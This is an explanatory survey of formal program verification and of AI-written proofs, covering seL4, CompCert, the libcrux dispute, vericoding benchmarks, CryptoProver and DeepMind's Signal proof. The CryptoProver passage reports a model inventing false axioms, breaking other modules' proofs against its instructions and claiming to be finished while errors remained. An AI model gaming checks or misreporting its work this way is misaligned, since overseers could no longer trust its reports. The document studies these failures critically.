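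1. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then S", because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because it can verify the proof step by step.
3. So if T proves L, it proves S. By the assumption, S then follows.
4. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then S". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By step 2, T proves that it proves L. Together with step 4, this gives a proof of S.

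If T proved the general principle for all actions, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If S is "0 = 1", the theorem also gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. There are several partial ways round it:

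- **Use a weaker logic for each successor.** A logic T₁₀ can include an axiom that whatever T₉ proves is true, T₉ can include the same axiom about T₈, and so on. A system that uses T₁₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉. After ten generations the logic is T₀, which can't approve another.
- **Check each proof.** A system that sees the actual proof can repeat its steps and doesn't need the general principle. But it can't approve the successor in advance, and somebody has to keep the checker in place.
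- **Verify the successor's code.** If a guard in the successor blocks certain actions, a proof about the guard can use the semantics of its code, without relying on anything the successor proves. This works only for requirements that such a guard can enforce.
- **Use probabilities.** Researchers have designed idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and can largely trust their own later judgements. They give up the certainty of proof, and the known designs are far too slow to run.

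People who use a proof assistant face the same limit. They can't prove its logic consistent using that logic alone, so they accept the logic as part of the trusted base.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, October 2026) examines what self-improvement can achieve if the checker stays fixed. It distinguishes finding acceptable solutions faster from being able to solve more tasks. In Lu's experiment, an agent repaired small logic programs with eight inputs and seven gates, each either AND, OR or XOR. When the agent used counterexamples from earlier failures, it needed an average of 10.42 calls to the verifier instead of 1,094, but both methods could solve the same 2,187 tasks.

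When the agent could change only the four gates next to the inputs, it could solve just 81 tasks, however well it searched. One task it couldn't solve was to output 1 if the first four inputs or the last four inputs are all 1. When the first four are 1 and the rest are 0, the output should be 1. But any combination of AND, OR and XOR gates outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, so the second half gives 0. The final gate is an AND, which the agent couldn't change, so the program outputs 0.

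Lu also considers systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose the same fixed test admits every new version, the same fixed procedure checks its answers, and all versions share the same limits on length and time. Then the tasks that all the admitted versions together could ever solve stay in the same broad complexity class as those a single version can solve. The result assumes that every admitted version is sound, meaning that the procedure accepts only correct answers from it. Lu says this must be proved separately and that checking the new version's syntax isn't enough to prove it. Lu doesn't claim that a sound admission test exists for arbitrary self-modifying software.

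## What has been verified at full scale, and what did the proofs miss?

Before AI systems could write proofs, people completed a few very large ones by hand, above all for an operating-system kernel, a compiler and cryptographic libraries. Other researchers then tried to break verified programs and found many faults, almost all in parts that had been assumed correct without proof.

### The seL4 kernel

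The kernel of an operating system is the part with unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program. This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only a few jobs, such as keeping programs' memory separate and passing messages between them. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof in Isabelle that the seL4 kernel's C code follows its specification. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into general tools and research and 11 into seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

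The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each operation does. A more detailed design, which the team wrote in the language Haskell and translated automatically into Isabelle, describes how the operation works. The third description is the C code. One description refines another if it allows only behavior that the other also allows. To prove refinement, the team defined which states of the two descriptions correspond, then showed that every step of the more detailed one has a matching step in the other that ends in a corresponding state.

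For example, the kernel must repeatedly choose which thread, or running task, goes next. The abstract specification allows it to choose any ready thread or an idle thread that does nothing. The detailed design picks a ready thread with the highest priority, which is one of the allowed choices, so the design refines the specification. A kernel that always chose the idle thread would also satisfy this part of the abstract specification. Anyone who needs urgent threads to go first has to rely on the detailed design, which the C code has also been proved to follow.

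The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop. The proof makes no assumptions about how other programs behave, so the theorem holds even if they are malicious. But the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the management of the processor's caches and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. They also left out the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines as verified. The team later checked the compiled kernel against the C code, so they no longer had to assume the compiler was correct.

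Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors. In one case, the hardware returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but the code checked for 0. The earlier proof about the detailed design had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. About half concerned bugs, including missing checks on what users passed to the kernel.

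### The CompCert compiler

Xavier Leroy and his colleagues built CompCert, which translates most of the C language into processor instructions. They proved that if CompCert produces a translation, and the original program has no undefined behaviour, the translation does only what the semantics of C allows the original to do. In 2009 Leroy reported that the work had taken 42,000 lines of Coq (now Rocq) and about three person-years. About three quarters of the lines were proof, and most of the rest were the compiler and the semantics of its languages.

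Leroy didn't have to verify every algorithm in CompCert. A compiler must decide which variables to keep in the processor's few registers, and two variables in use at the same time can't share one. In CompCert, an unverified program proposes an assignment and a verified checker looks for conflicts. If the checker finds one, CompCert stops with an error. This doesn't violate the theorem, which covers only programs that CompCert translates. A compiler that always stopped with an error would also satisfy the theorem, so only use and testing show that CompCert is a useful compiler.

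Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested CompCert and other C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that have no undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the final values of the variables. If one compiler's result differed from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes silently produced wrong code.

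This was true of CompCert too, but its wrong code came from parts the proof didn't cover, mainly an unverified stage that prepared the C text for the verified ones. Another bug came from the model of the processor. CompCert tried to reserve 44,432 bytes with an instruction that has room only for numbers up to about 32,000. The model didn't include this limit, so the proof couldn't detect the problem, though a later tool rejected the instruction. After Leroy's team made repairs, CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith found no wrong code, despite about six years of processor time spent testing it. Random testing checks only a sample of programs, as Dijkstra pointed out, but the same testing had found errors in the middle stages of all the other compilers.

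### Cryptographic libraries

Cryptography suits verification because the specification is often a short formula, while the code is long and intricate to make it fast. For example, a processor can't hold a 255-bit number in one register, so programs split it into pieces and carry digits from one piece to the next. A missed carry may affect so few inputs that tests never include one.

HACL* is a library of cryptographic algorithms written in F*, a language that combines programs with specifications and uses an SMT solver for many of the proofs. Bhargavan (2026), one of its developers, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it contains 245,000 lines of F*, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The proofs show that the code uses memory safely and computes what the mathematical specifications require. Firefox and Linux use HACL*, as does the Tezos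 blockchain, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database. Users still have to trust F*, the C compiler and the tool that generates the C.

In the library's nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to particular machines, for instance in code that handles byte order.

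In May 2026 Apple published proofs for two newer algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. The proofs take more than 50,000 steps in Isabelle and cover C and hand-written processor instructions. While writing them, Apple's engineers found that an early version of ML-DSA lacked a step, which in rare cases could have led to wrong output that the existing tests would not have detected. They also found an error in someone else's published proof. Apple still assumes that the compiler is correct, and one of its tools couldn't cover every message length in ML-DSA, so part of that code depends on tests.

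### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages get lost. Pedro Fonseca and his colleagues read and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct:

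- **Interface code (11 bugs).** This is the unverified code between the proved part and the operating system. In Chapar, a network message that arrived twice could make the data inconsistent. In Verdi, a restarting server could treat any failure to open its saved data as a sign that there was none.
- **Specifications (3 bugs).** The developers of one system intended it to carry out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this.
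- **Verification tools (2 bugs).** In one case, a crash of the prover could make the surrounding tool report success.

Fonseca's team then built a testing tool aimed at these boundaries, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### The dispute of February 2026

The company Cryspen advertised libcrux, its cryptographic library in Rust, as formally verified. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on different machines. The cause was unverified code that replaced a missing processor instruction.

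On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* described four more faults in libcrux and a related library, and later added a fifth. One was in a 32-bit counter that must never repeat a value under the same key. After about 4.3 billion messages it would restart from zero, and an attacker could then break the encryption. Symbolic Software accused Cryspen of "verification theater", meaning proofs that look rigorous but aren't, and of fixing the November bug without telling its users.

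Bhargavan, who leads Cryspen's research, replied a week later. He admitted that he had introduced the November bug. But he wrote that libcrux was an early release and that its documentation stated which modules Cryspen had verified. He said that bugs in unverified parts were to be expected, and that so far "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) responded with three bugs. (CE Labs is a cryptographic engineering spin-off that Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) introduced in June, and the critic's posts now use its name.) The clearest case is in CE Labs' specification of ML-KEM. ML-KEM shortens numbers below 3,329 to d bits and later expands them. To expand x, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before dividing,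 then dropping the fraction. Here it should add 2^(d−1), but the specification added 1,664, which is the right amount for shortening, where the divisor is 3,329. So with d = 1, it expanded 0 to 832 instead of 0. The post claims that the specification is wrong on every input for five values of d. That is true for four of them, but for d = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

The running code had the right constant, so a sound checker would have rejected any proof that the code met this specification, which would have revealed the mistake. According to Symbolic Software, the build settings made the checker accept the relevant module without proof. The same happened to a false lemma stating that a function for reading 12-bit numbers returns only 0 or 1. That module was on a list of slow ones that the checker skipped by default, although Cryspen's documentation listed it as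 fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that included the slow modules.

Five days later Symbolic Software (2026) reported two places where the ML-DSA code violated the standard, including a check on signatures that never took effect. It also reported that some processor instructions were specified incorrectly, which made an axiom false. Cryspen fixed the two faults in the code in March and credited the finder. An outside advisory, VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes*, records several of the earlier faults as real and fixed. Since February, Cryspen has promised in its *Security Policy* to publish an advisory for every release that fixes bugs.

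*Verification Theatre*, by Kobeissi of Symbolic Software (2026), lists thirteen faults. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. None of the thirteen was in running code that a completed proof covered, so Bhargavan's sentence holds if "code" means the code that runs. But Symbolic Software was right that users couldn't rely on Cryspen's own list of what it had verified.

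### Faults at the edge of the proof

CompCert, the distributed systems and libcrux failed in similar places: the specification, the model of the machine, the code next to the verified part, and the tools. Csmith's random programs went through both the verified and unverified stages of CompCert, so reviewers' choice of where to look can't explain where its bugs were found.

A fault at the boundary of the verified code can do as much damage as one inside it. If the interface code loses a server's data, a correct protocol doesn't help. Verification still leaves reviewers and testers with much less to examine, provided they know where the boundary is. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both, but the projects differed greatly in how well they documented their limits and whether they actually ran their proofs.

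A proof about a program also depends on a correct translation of that program into the prover's language. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) studied the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F*. He wrote five insecure programs that passed their tests and that the tool translated without a warning.

### Two old objections

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, whom Floyd had partly credited for his proof methods, attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem only as colleagues read its proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. Nobody would do this for proofs about programs, they said, because those proofs are so long and dull. A machine that printed "verified" would not solve this, they argued,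 because someone would have to trust that program too.

The usual reply is that people no longer need to read every proof if they can examine the checker. Thousands of users rely on the same proof assistant, so its small kernel gets the kind of scrutiny that De Millo and his co-authors wanted. Klein and colleagues pointed out that Isabelle can also write out a proof for a separate, simpler checker.

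This answers the objection for proofs, as long as somebody runs the checker, but not for specifications, which people still have to read. The wrong constant in libcrux was public for about eighteen months before a hostile reader noticed it. seL4's abstract specification is 4,900 lines long, and far fewer people have studied it than have studied a well-known theorem.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different problem in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that no proof can guarantee what a program will do on a real computer. A proof about a program starts from axioms about what each instruction does. Only observation can support the claim that a physical machine obeys those axioms, and observation never gives certainty.

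Many computer scientists replied angrily that nobody in the field had claimed otherwise. Hoare had listed the hardware among his assumptions in 1969, and Klein and colleagues wrote that verification "can never be absolute". Fetzer's point is correct, and it sometimes matters in practice. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The proof about seL4's C code remained valid, but the seL4 developers had to change how their kernel uses memory on those chips.

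Proofs are still useful even though they depend on facts that nobody can prove. An engineer's calculations for a bridge depend on such facts about steel, and they are still worth doing. With a proof, a user mainly has to worry about the specification instead of the program. The user still has to rely on the processor, but millions of other people test it every day.

### The cost of change

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also argued that real programs change constantly, and they saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original. The seL4 team's records allow a comparison:

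| Change to seL4 | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Low, and roughly in proportion to the size of the change |
| A new system call that combines existing ones | Less than one person-week, after one day to design and write it |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the earlier verification work |
| A new way to answer messages | About 1 person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

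Each repair took less work than the original proof, so the objection was too pessimistic. But the size of a code change does not reliably predict how much proof work it needs. The last change affected less than 5% of the code. It gave the program that receives a message a permission to reply, which the kernel creates on the spot and deletes after one use. Many invariants depended on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only under tightly controlled conditions. Some of those conditions did not hold for the new operation, so the team had to change the invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

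Klein and colleagues noted that a verified kernel needs no fixes for implementation bugs, which are otherwise a frequent reason to change code. This is true only of the verified part, and only if the proof's assumptions hold.

A proof can also stop working when the code stays the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Ochem, the product chief of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, describes memory-copying code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. A newer version of the prover searched differently and could no longer complete the proof. Ochem knew he could repair it by finding the failed checks, allowing more time and adding hints, but he expected this to take several days and put it off for years. In 2026 an AI agent did it in about an hour. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that another system, once it had the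 main specifications, proved the portable version of a library's code in 11.4 hours, but did not prove the versions that use special processor instructions.

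## How far has AI lowered the cost of proof?

Since 2025, AI systems have written proofs about real cryptographic code in hours or weeks, where specialists would have expected to spend months or years. In nearly all of these systems, a language model proposes a proof, a verifier checks it, and the model tries again if the check fails. People still supply most of the specifications, and published costs often exclude that work.

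### The propose-and-check loop

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, tested nine language models with a simple version of the loop:

1. The model receives a specification, with gaps where it should write code or proof.
2. It fills in the gaps.
3. A script looks for known ways to cheat, such as a command that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof.
4. The verifier checks the completed file. If it accepts, the task is finished.
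5. Otherwise the error messages go into the model's next prompt, and the model tries again. Most tasks allowed five attempts.

Suppose the model has to supply the invariant for the division program in Dafny. Three attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Proposed invariant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = q·y + r | Rejected: the postcondition r ≥ 0 doesn't follow |
| 2 | x = q·y + r and r > 0 | Rejected: r is 0 before the loop if x is 0 |
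| 3 | x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0 | Accepted |

Each error message narrows down what is wrong, and if the model is good enough, the loop needs little else. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a system that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. The full system combined a language model with a specialised prover and a method for ranking partial proofs. Its developers later found that the simplest version, with only the language model and error messages from Lean, could prove the same nine results, though it cost more on the hardest ones. They compared the versions on problems they already knew the system could solve, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 353 the simple version would have solved.

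Developers can also use the verifier to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many proofs, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones the verifier accepts. Cade Metz of the New York Times reports that AI systems learn to write better Lean this way, but that training them to verify software is significantly harder than training them on mathematics.

### What the benchmark scores measure

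Published success rates differ widely, partly because the tests give the model different amounts of help:

- **Specification and code.** The model writes only the proof. For the division program, it would add the invariant.
- **Specification only.** The model writes both the code and the proof. Bursuc and colleagues call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from a plain description and nobody proves anything about it.
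- **Plain language only.** The model must also write the specification. From "divide x by y and give the remainder", it would have to work out that y can't be 0 and that the remainder must be smaller than y.

Models that were given both the specification and the code already scored high in 2025. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, the best score by a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later, according to Bursuc and colleagues. The later figure rises to 96% if it counts every program that at least one of several models could verify.

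For vericoding, Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. They reported about 4,000 of the Lean tasks separately because those had weaker specifications. These are the results for the rest:

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
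| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Many of the tasks are the same problems translated for different verifiers, and the choice of verifier greatly affects how many get solved. One set of 62 tasks is on arithmetic with very large numbers, for example adding two numbers stored as lists of binary digits. The nine models together solved 30 of these in Dafny, 8 in Lean and 3 in Verus, with ten attempts each.

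Dafny's integers have no upper limit, and its SMT solver does most of the small proof steps. Verus uses Rust's real integer types, so the model also has to prove that nothing overflows. In Lean, the model has to supply more of the proof. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models had mostly learned Lean from mathematics. They also note that a person writing Lean sees the remaining goals all the time, while the models saw them only after each of their five attempts.

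The models wrote code easily but had trouble proving it correct. In a separate test on one set of problems, adding a plain-language description to the formal specification did not significantly improve the results.

A model can succeed on this benchmark with a valid proof that doesn't solve the intended problem. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language.

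Producing verified code from a plain-language description is harder than starting from a formal specification, because the system has to get the specification, the code and the proof all right. For example, if it got the specification right 60% of the time, the code 90% and the proof 50%, and these were independent, it would succeed in 27% of cases. A benchmark also needs a way to judge the specification itself, since otherwise a system could get a perfect score by writing specifications that every program meets.

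The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer systems do much better. On its *Aleph prover* page, the company Logical Intelligence claims a score of 100% on Verina, a benchmark of 189 Lean problems, and gives 96.8% for Harmonic's prover Aristotle. The nine models of 2025 together solved 25% of the Verina problems. However, Verina's tasks give different amounts of help, so these scores are comparable only if the systems started from the same material. The newer figures also come from a company that sells one of the provers.

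### Cryptographic libraries

Most solutions in the vericoding benchmark are shorter than 100 lines. A library has many modules that depend on one another, and a change that completes one proof can break another.

CryptoProver, the system behind *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, works on entire Rust libraries. The 11.4-hour proof from the previous section covered curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve arithmetic library used by the messaging app Signal. Using the language model cost $466.99. The model wrote the specifications of the internal functions and all the proofs connecting them to the library's public functions. When it wrote a false internal specification, it found a counterexample with the verifier's help and corrected the specification. Verus then accepted the entire library without any change to the code that runs.

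Three people had earlier spent five months verifying the same library by hand. The two figures aren't directly comparable, as CryptoProver's developers acknowledge. The five months are calendar time, not hours worked. CryptoProver also started with material that people had prepared: the specifications of the public functions, the definitions they use, a library of arithmetic facts, 48 axioms, and a list of the modules in the order to prove them. The developers had also tuned the system on this same library. The run shows that the part of the proof between a good specification and finished code has become much easier, but it doesn't measure how much human work remains.

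An earlier version of CryptoProver shows why the loop has to check more than whether the verifier accepts a proof. It started with 1,178 missing proofs and reported that 97.1% of the library was finished. A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the model had invented, 10 of them false. Another five broke proofs in other modules. The model's instructions prohibited both, but no software enforced those instructions. The developers did automatically enforce one rule against changing the specification being proved, and it held for all 451 rounds.

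In a fresh session, the model proved corrected versions of all 11 claims for $45. The developers added automatic checks for invented axioms, broken modules and other shortcuts, and CryptoProver no longer relies on the model's own reports of success. When they ran the same model without these checks or the rest of CryptoProver's software, it ran for 7.42 hours, cost $1,117.17 and reported that it had finished, although seven errors remained. This was a single run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

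The developers also applied CryptoProver to an implementation of ChaCha20, a widely used encryption method with a public standard. They wrote the formal specification themselves, and a somewhat older model proved that the portable version of the code met it in 15 minutes for $4.14.

Both proofs show that the code computes what its specification requires, but not that the encryption is secure or that an attacker can't work out a key by measuring how long the code takes to run.

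Microsoft's work on its library SymCrypt gives another estimate of the cost. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where AI agents write the proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, at an average cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. The cost varied widely between algorithms and models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of the proofs, which were longer than a person would have written, but only 14 had more than 500 lines. Theorems with proofs under 100 lines make up more than half of the total.

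At that rate, proofs for 10,000 lines of Rust would cost tens of thousands of dollars. By comparison, the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. But the rate may not carry over to kernels, because a kernel has many invariants that every operation must preserve, while cryptographic functions usually compute a definite result from their inputs.

There are fewer figures for other kinds of software. In June 2026 Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, presented a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that could use memory unsafely. The proof took 27 working days with AI and would have taken an estimated five to six months without it, about four to five times as long. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel moved the verified C compiler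 CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original had taken about three person-years by 2009, and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* puts the whole effort at six years. Unlike the original developers, though, the agents could start from finished specifications and proofs.

### Signal and AlphaProof Code

In April 2026 two organisations announced Signal Shot, a challenge to verify Signal's encryption, according to *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026), a report from a workshop in Paris. The challenge is a joint effort of Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO. It covers both the protocol and its Rust code, which the participants plan to translate into Lean with Aeneas.

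About seven months later, in November, Google DeepMind announced a large result on Signal using a different approach. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write proofs in Lean. The agents worked from the compiled program instead of the Rust code, so the result doesn't depend on a compiler or on a translation of Rust into Lean. The project took four weeks.

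Google DeepMind verified a small program built around libsignal, the library that handles encryption in the Signal app. The program was compiled for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the program covers sessions and messages between two people, not all of libsignal.

The work had several stages, according to Tom's Hardware:

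1. The researchers decided what to verify and wrote instructions for different kinds of agent, such as specification writers and proof workers.
2. Agents wrote a semantics for the machine: what each processor instruction does, how registers and memory work, and how a Linux process behaves.
3. The researchers and agents wrote specifications of what Signal's encryption should achieve.
4. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol, and another 5.3 million to show that the processor instructions carry it out correctly.
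5. Agents went through the result and marked about 1% of it for people to review.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification. The summary of DeepMind's announcement gives "over three million lines" of proof, while several press accounts give more than six million.

Proofs about machine instructions are long even for small programs. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified program that generates machine code while it runs. It has 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, about 75 for each line of C, compared with 23 for seL4. However, the Lean total includes separate proofs for two kinds of processor.

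The trusted base of the Signal proof includes about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. This is less than half a percent of the proof's length, but more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification.

### What the Signal proof covers

The proof concerns two parts of the protocol. The first, PQXDH, lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline, using information that person left on a server. PQXDH is designed to keep messages confidential even from someone who records them now and gets a quantum computer later. But it still confirms the other person's identity using older mathematics, which a quantum computer might break.

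The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys. Each phone calculates new keys from old ones with a function that nobody can practically reverse, then deletes the old ones. Someone who copies the keys from a phone after message 100 therefore can't work out the key to message 99. They could still calculate the key to message 101, so the phones also regularly exchange fresh random values and mix them into the keys. After such an exchange, an attacker who no longer has access to the phone can't read later messages.

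The agents proved that messages stay confidential, that each person is communicating with the intended partner, and that the keys protect messages before and after certain temporary break-ins. The proof assumes that each low-level cryptographic function behaves as its short description requires, which the agents didn't prove.

If the assumed functions include elliptic-curve arithmetic, the CryptoProver result overlaps with them, because Signal uses curve25519-dalek. But the two proofs can't be combined as they are, because CryptoProver's is in Verus and concerns Rust code, while the other is in Lean and concerns processor instructions.

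The DeepMind team also tested whether their specifications could detect real faults. They reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long before, each into a separate copy of the code. For each copy, the agents proved that the code was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure, since the agents might have stopped before finding a proof. It shows that the specifications can detect these two bugs, though they might still miss others. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the current code, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

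The team spent most of its effort on the specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes the team's conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also found that comparing real code with published work on the protocol was a "stress test for the literature".

Kohli and Chaudhuri claim that nobody had verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol before, with or without AI. Earlier projects such as HACL* verified the algorithms that protocols use. UA.News reports that the Signal Foundation's earlier work on verifying parts of its code helped the DeepMind team work faster, so the four weeks don't include all the work behind the result.

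### Companies and remaining unknowns

According to Metz, the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence now want to sell this kind of verification, and Anthropic and OpenAI are working on it too. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, is also one of CryptoProver's developers. The companies expect demand because AI systems have become very good at finding and exploiting bugs, and a proof can rule out whole classes of them.

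DeepMind funded the largest project, the Signal work, and hasn't disclosed what it cost. The project took four weeks of calendar time, but that could involve a few agents or many thousands, and there is no public figure for the researchers' hours. The costs reported for CryptoProver and SymCrypt are more informative, but they mainly cover running the models.

It is also unclear how expensive the proofs will be to maintain, which CryptoProver's developers call a pressing open question. If an agent can rewrite a broken proof for a few dollars, it may not matter that people find the old one hard to read. But a change that alters the specification still needs someone who understands what the library is supposed to do.

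Most of these projects also had an unusually clear target. ChaCha20 and ML-KEM have public standards, Signal publishes descriptions of its protocol, and CompCert came with finished specifications. Most software has no such description. A company that wants to verify its billing system would first have to decide exactly what the system should do when a customer cancels halfway through a month, pays in another currency, or has two conflicting discounts. Kohli and Chaudhuri hope to extend the method to medical devices and power grids, where people would also have to describe the equipment the software controls.

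Metz points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. The Signal proof covers the encryption but not the rest of the app, so the encryption would still meet its specification if an attacker added code that copied messages from the screen.

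## Can proofs written by AI systems be trusted?

If a sound checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the checker's axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. An accepted proof can still mislead people. The theorem may be too weak or omit a property they care about, the program may depend on code that the proof doesn't cover, or the checker may have a bug. Human authors face these problems too, but AI systems make them more pressing, because a system that keeps trying until a checker accepts something may find a gap in the checks before it finds a proof.

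### Empty and weak statements

A program without a postcondition is easy to verify, because there is hardly anything to prove. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often AI-written programs pass in this way. They rebuilt a system from 2025 in which a language model writes programs in Dafny. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 attempts. Of the accepted programs:

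- 94.7% had no postcondition at all.
- 3.4% had a postcondition that didn't refer to a separately defined specification.
- 1.9% had a postcondition that did.

For the first group, Dafny proved properties such as termination, but no general claim about the results. The likely cause is the example in the prompt, which came from the original system. It showed a program with no postcondition, followed by a few test cases written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and tests them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues object to summing up the original system's output as "99.1% verified", but they don't blame the system, which worked as its designers described.

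A postcondition that refers to a specification doesn't help if the specification is weak. Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny it could look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], this program returns 0 instead of 7. The postcondition only requires 0 ≥ 0, so Dafny accepts the program. The proof is vacuous, like the proof about a sorting program that always returns an empty list. The name `MaxCorrect` may lead a reader to assume that the specification is right, but it has no effect on the proof. A better specification would have a precondition that the list isn't empty, and would require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. The program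 could return 100 if the result didn't have to be in the list, or 3 if larger numbers were allowed in the list.

Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference doesn't prove that a postcondition is vacuous. A complete postcondition written directly into the program, such as `ensures r == 2 * x`, would count among the 3.4%. A named specification that is always true would count among the 1.9%.

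They also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postcondition lacks such a reference and translates the finished Dafny code into Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed tests that the system hadn't seen, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Weak specifications, translation errors or faulty tests could explain these failures, and the figures don't separate the causes.

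### Properties that nobody specified

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes about 78,000 lines of security software in SPARK. AI agents wrote almost all the code and proofs, while Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results. SPARK's verifier proved all 49,280 verification conditions. For most modules, this ruled out run-time errors such as overflow but didn't show that the code computed the right output.

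One module handles connections in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two computers derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of those values. The verifier accepted the code because the order wasn't in any specification. The opening exchange with a standard SSH program worked because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted message failed. If Philipp had only connected two copies of the agent's program to each other, the test would have passed, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

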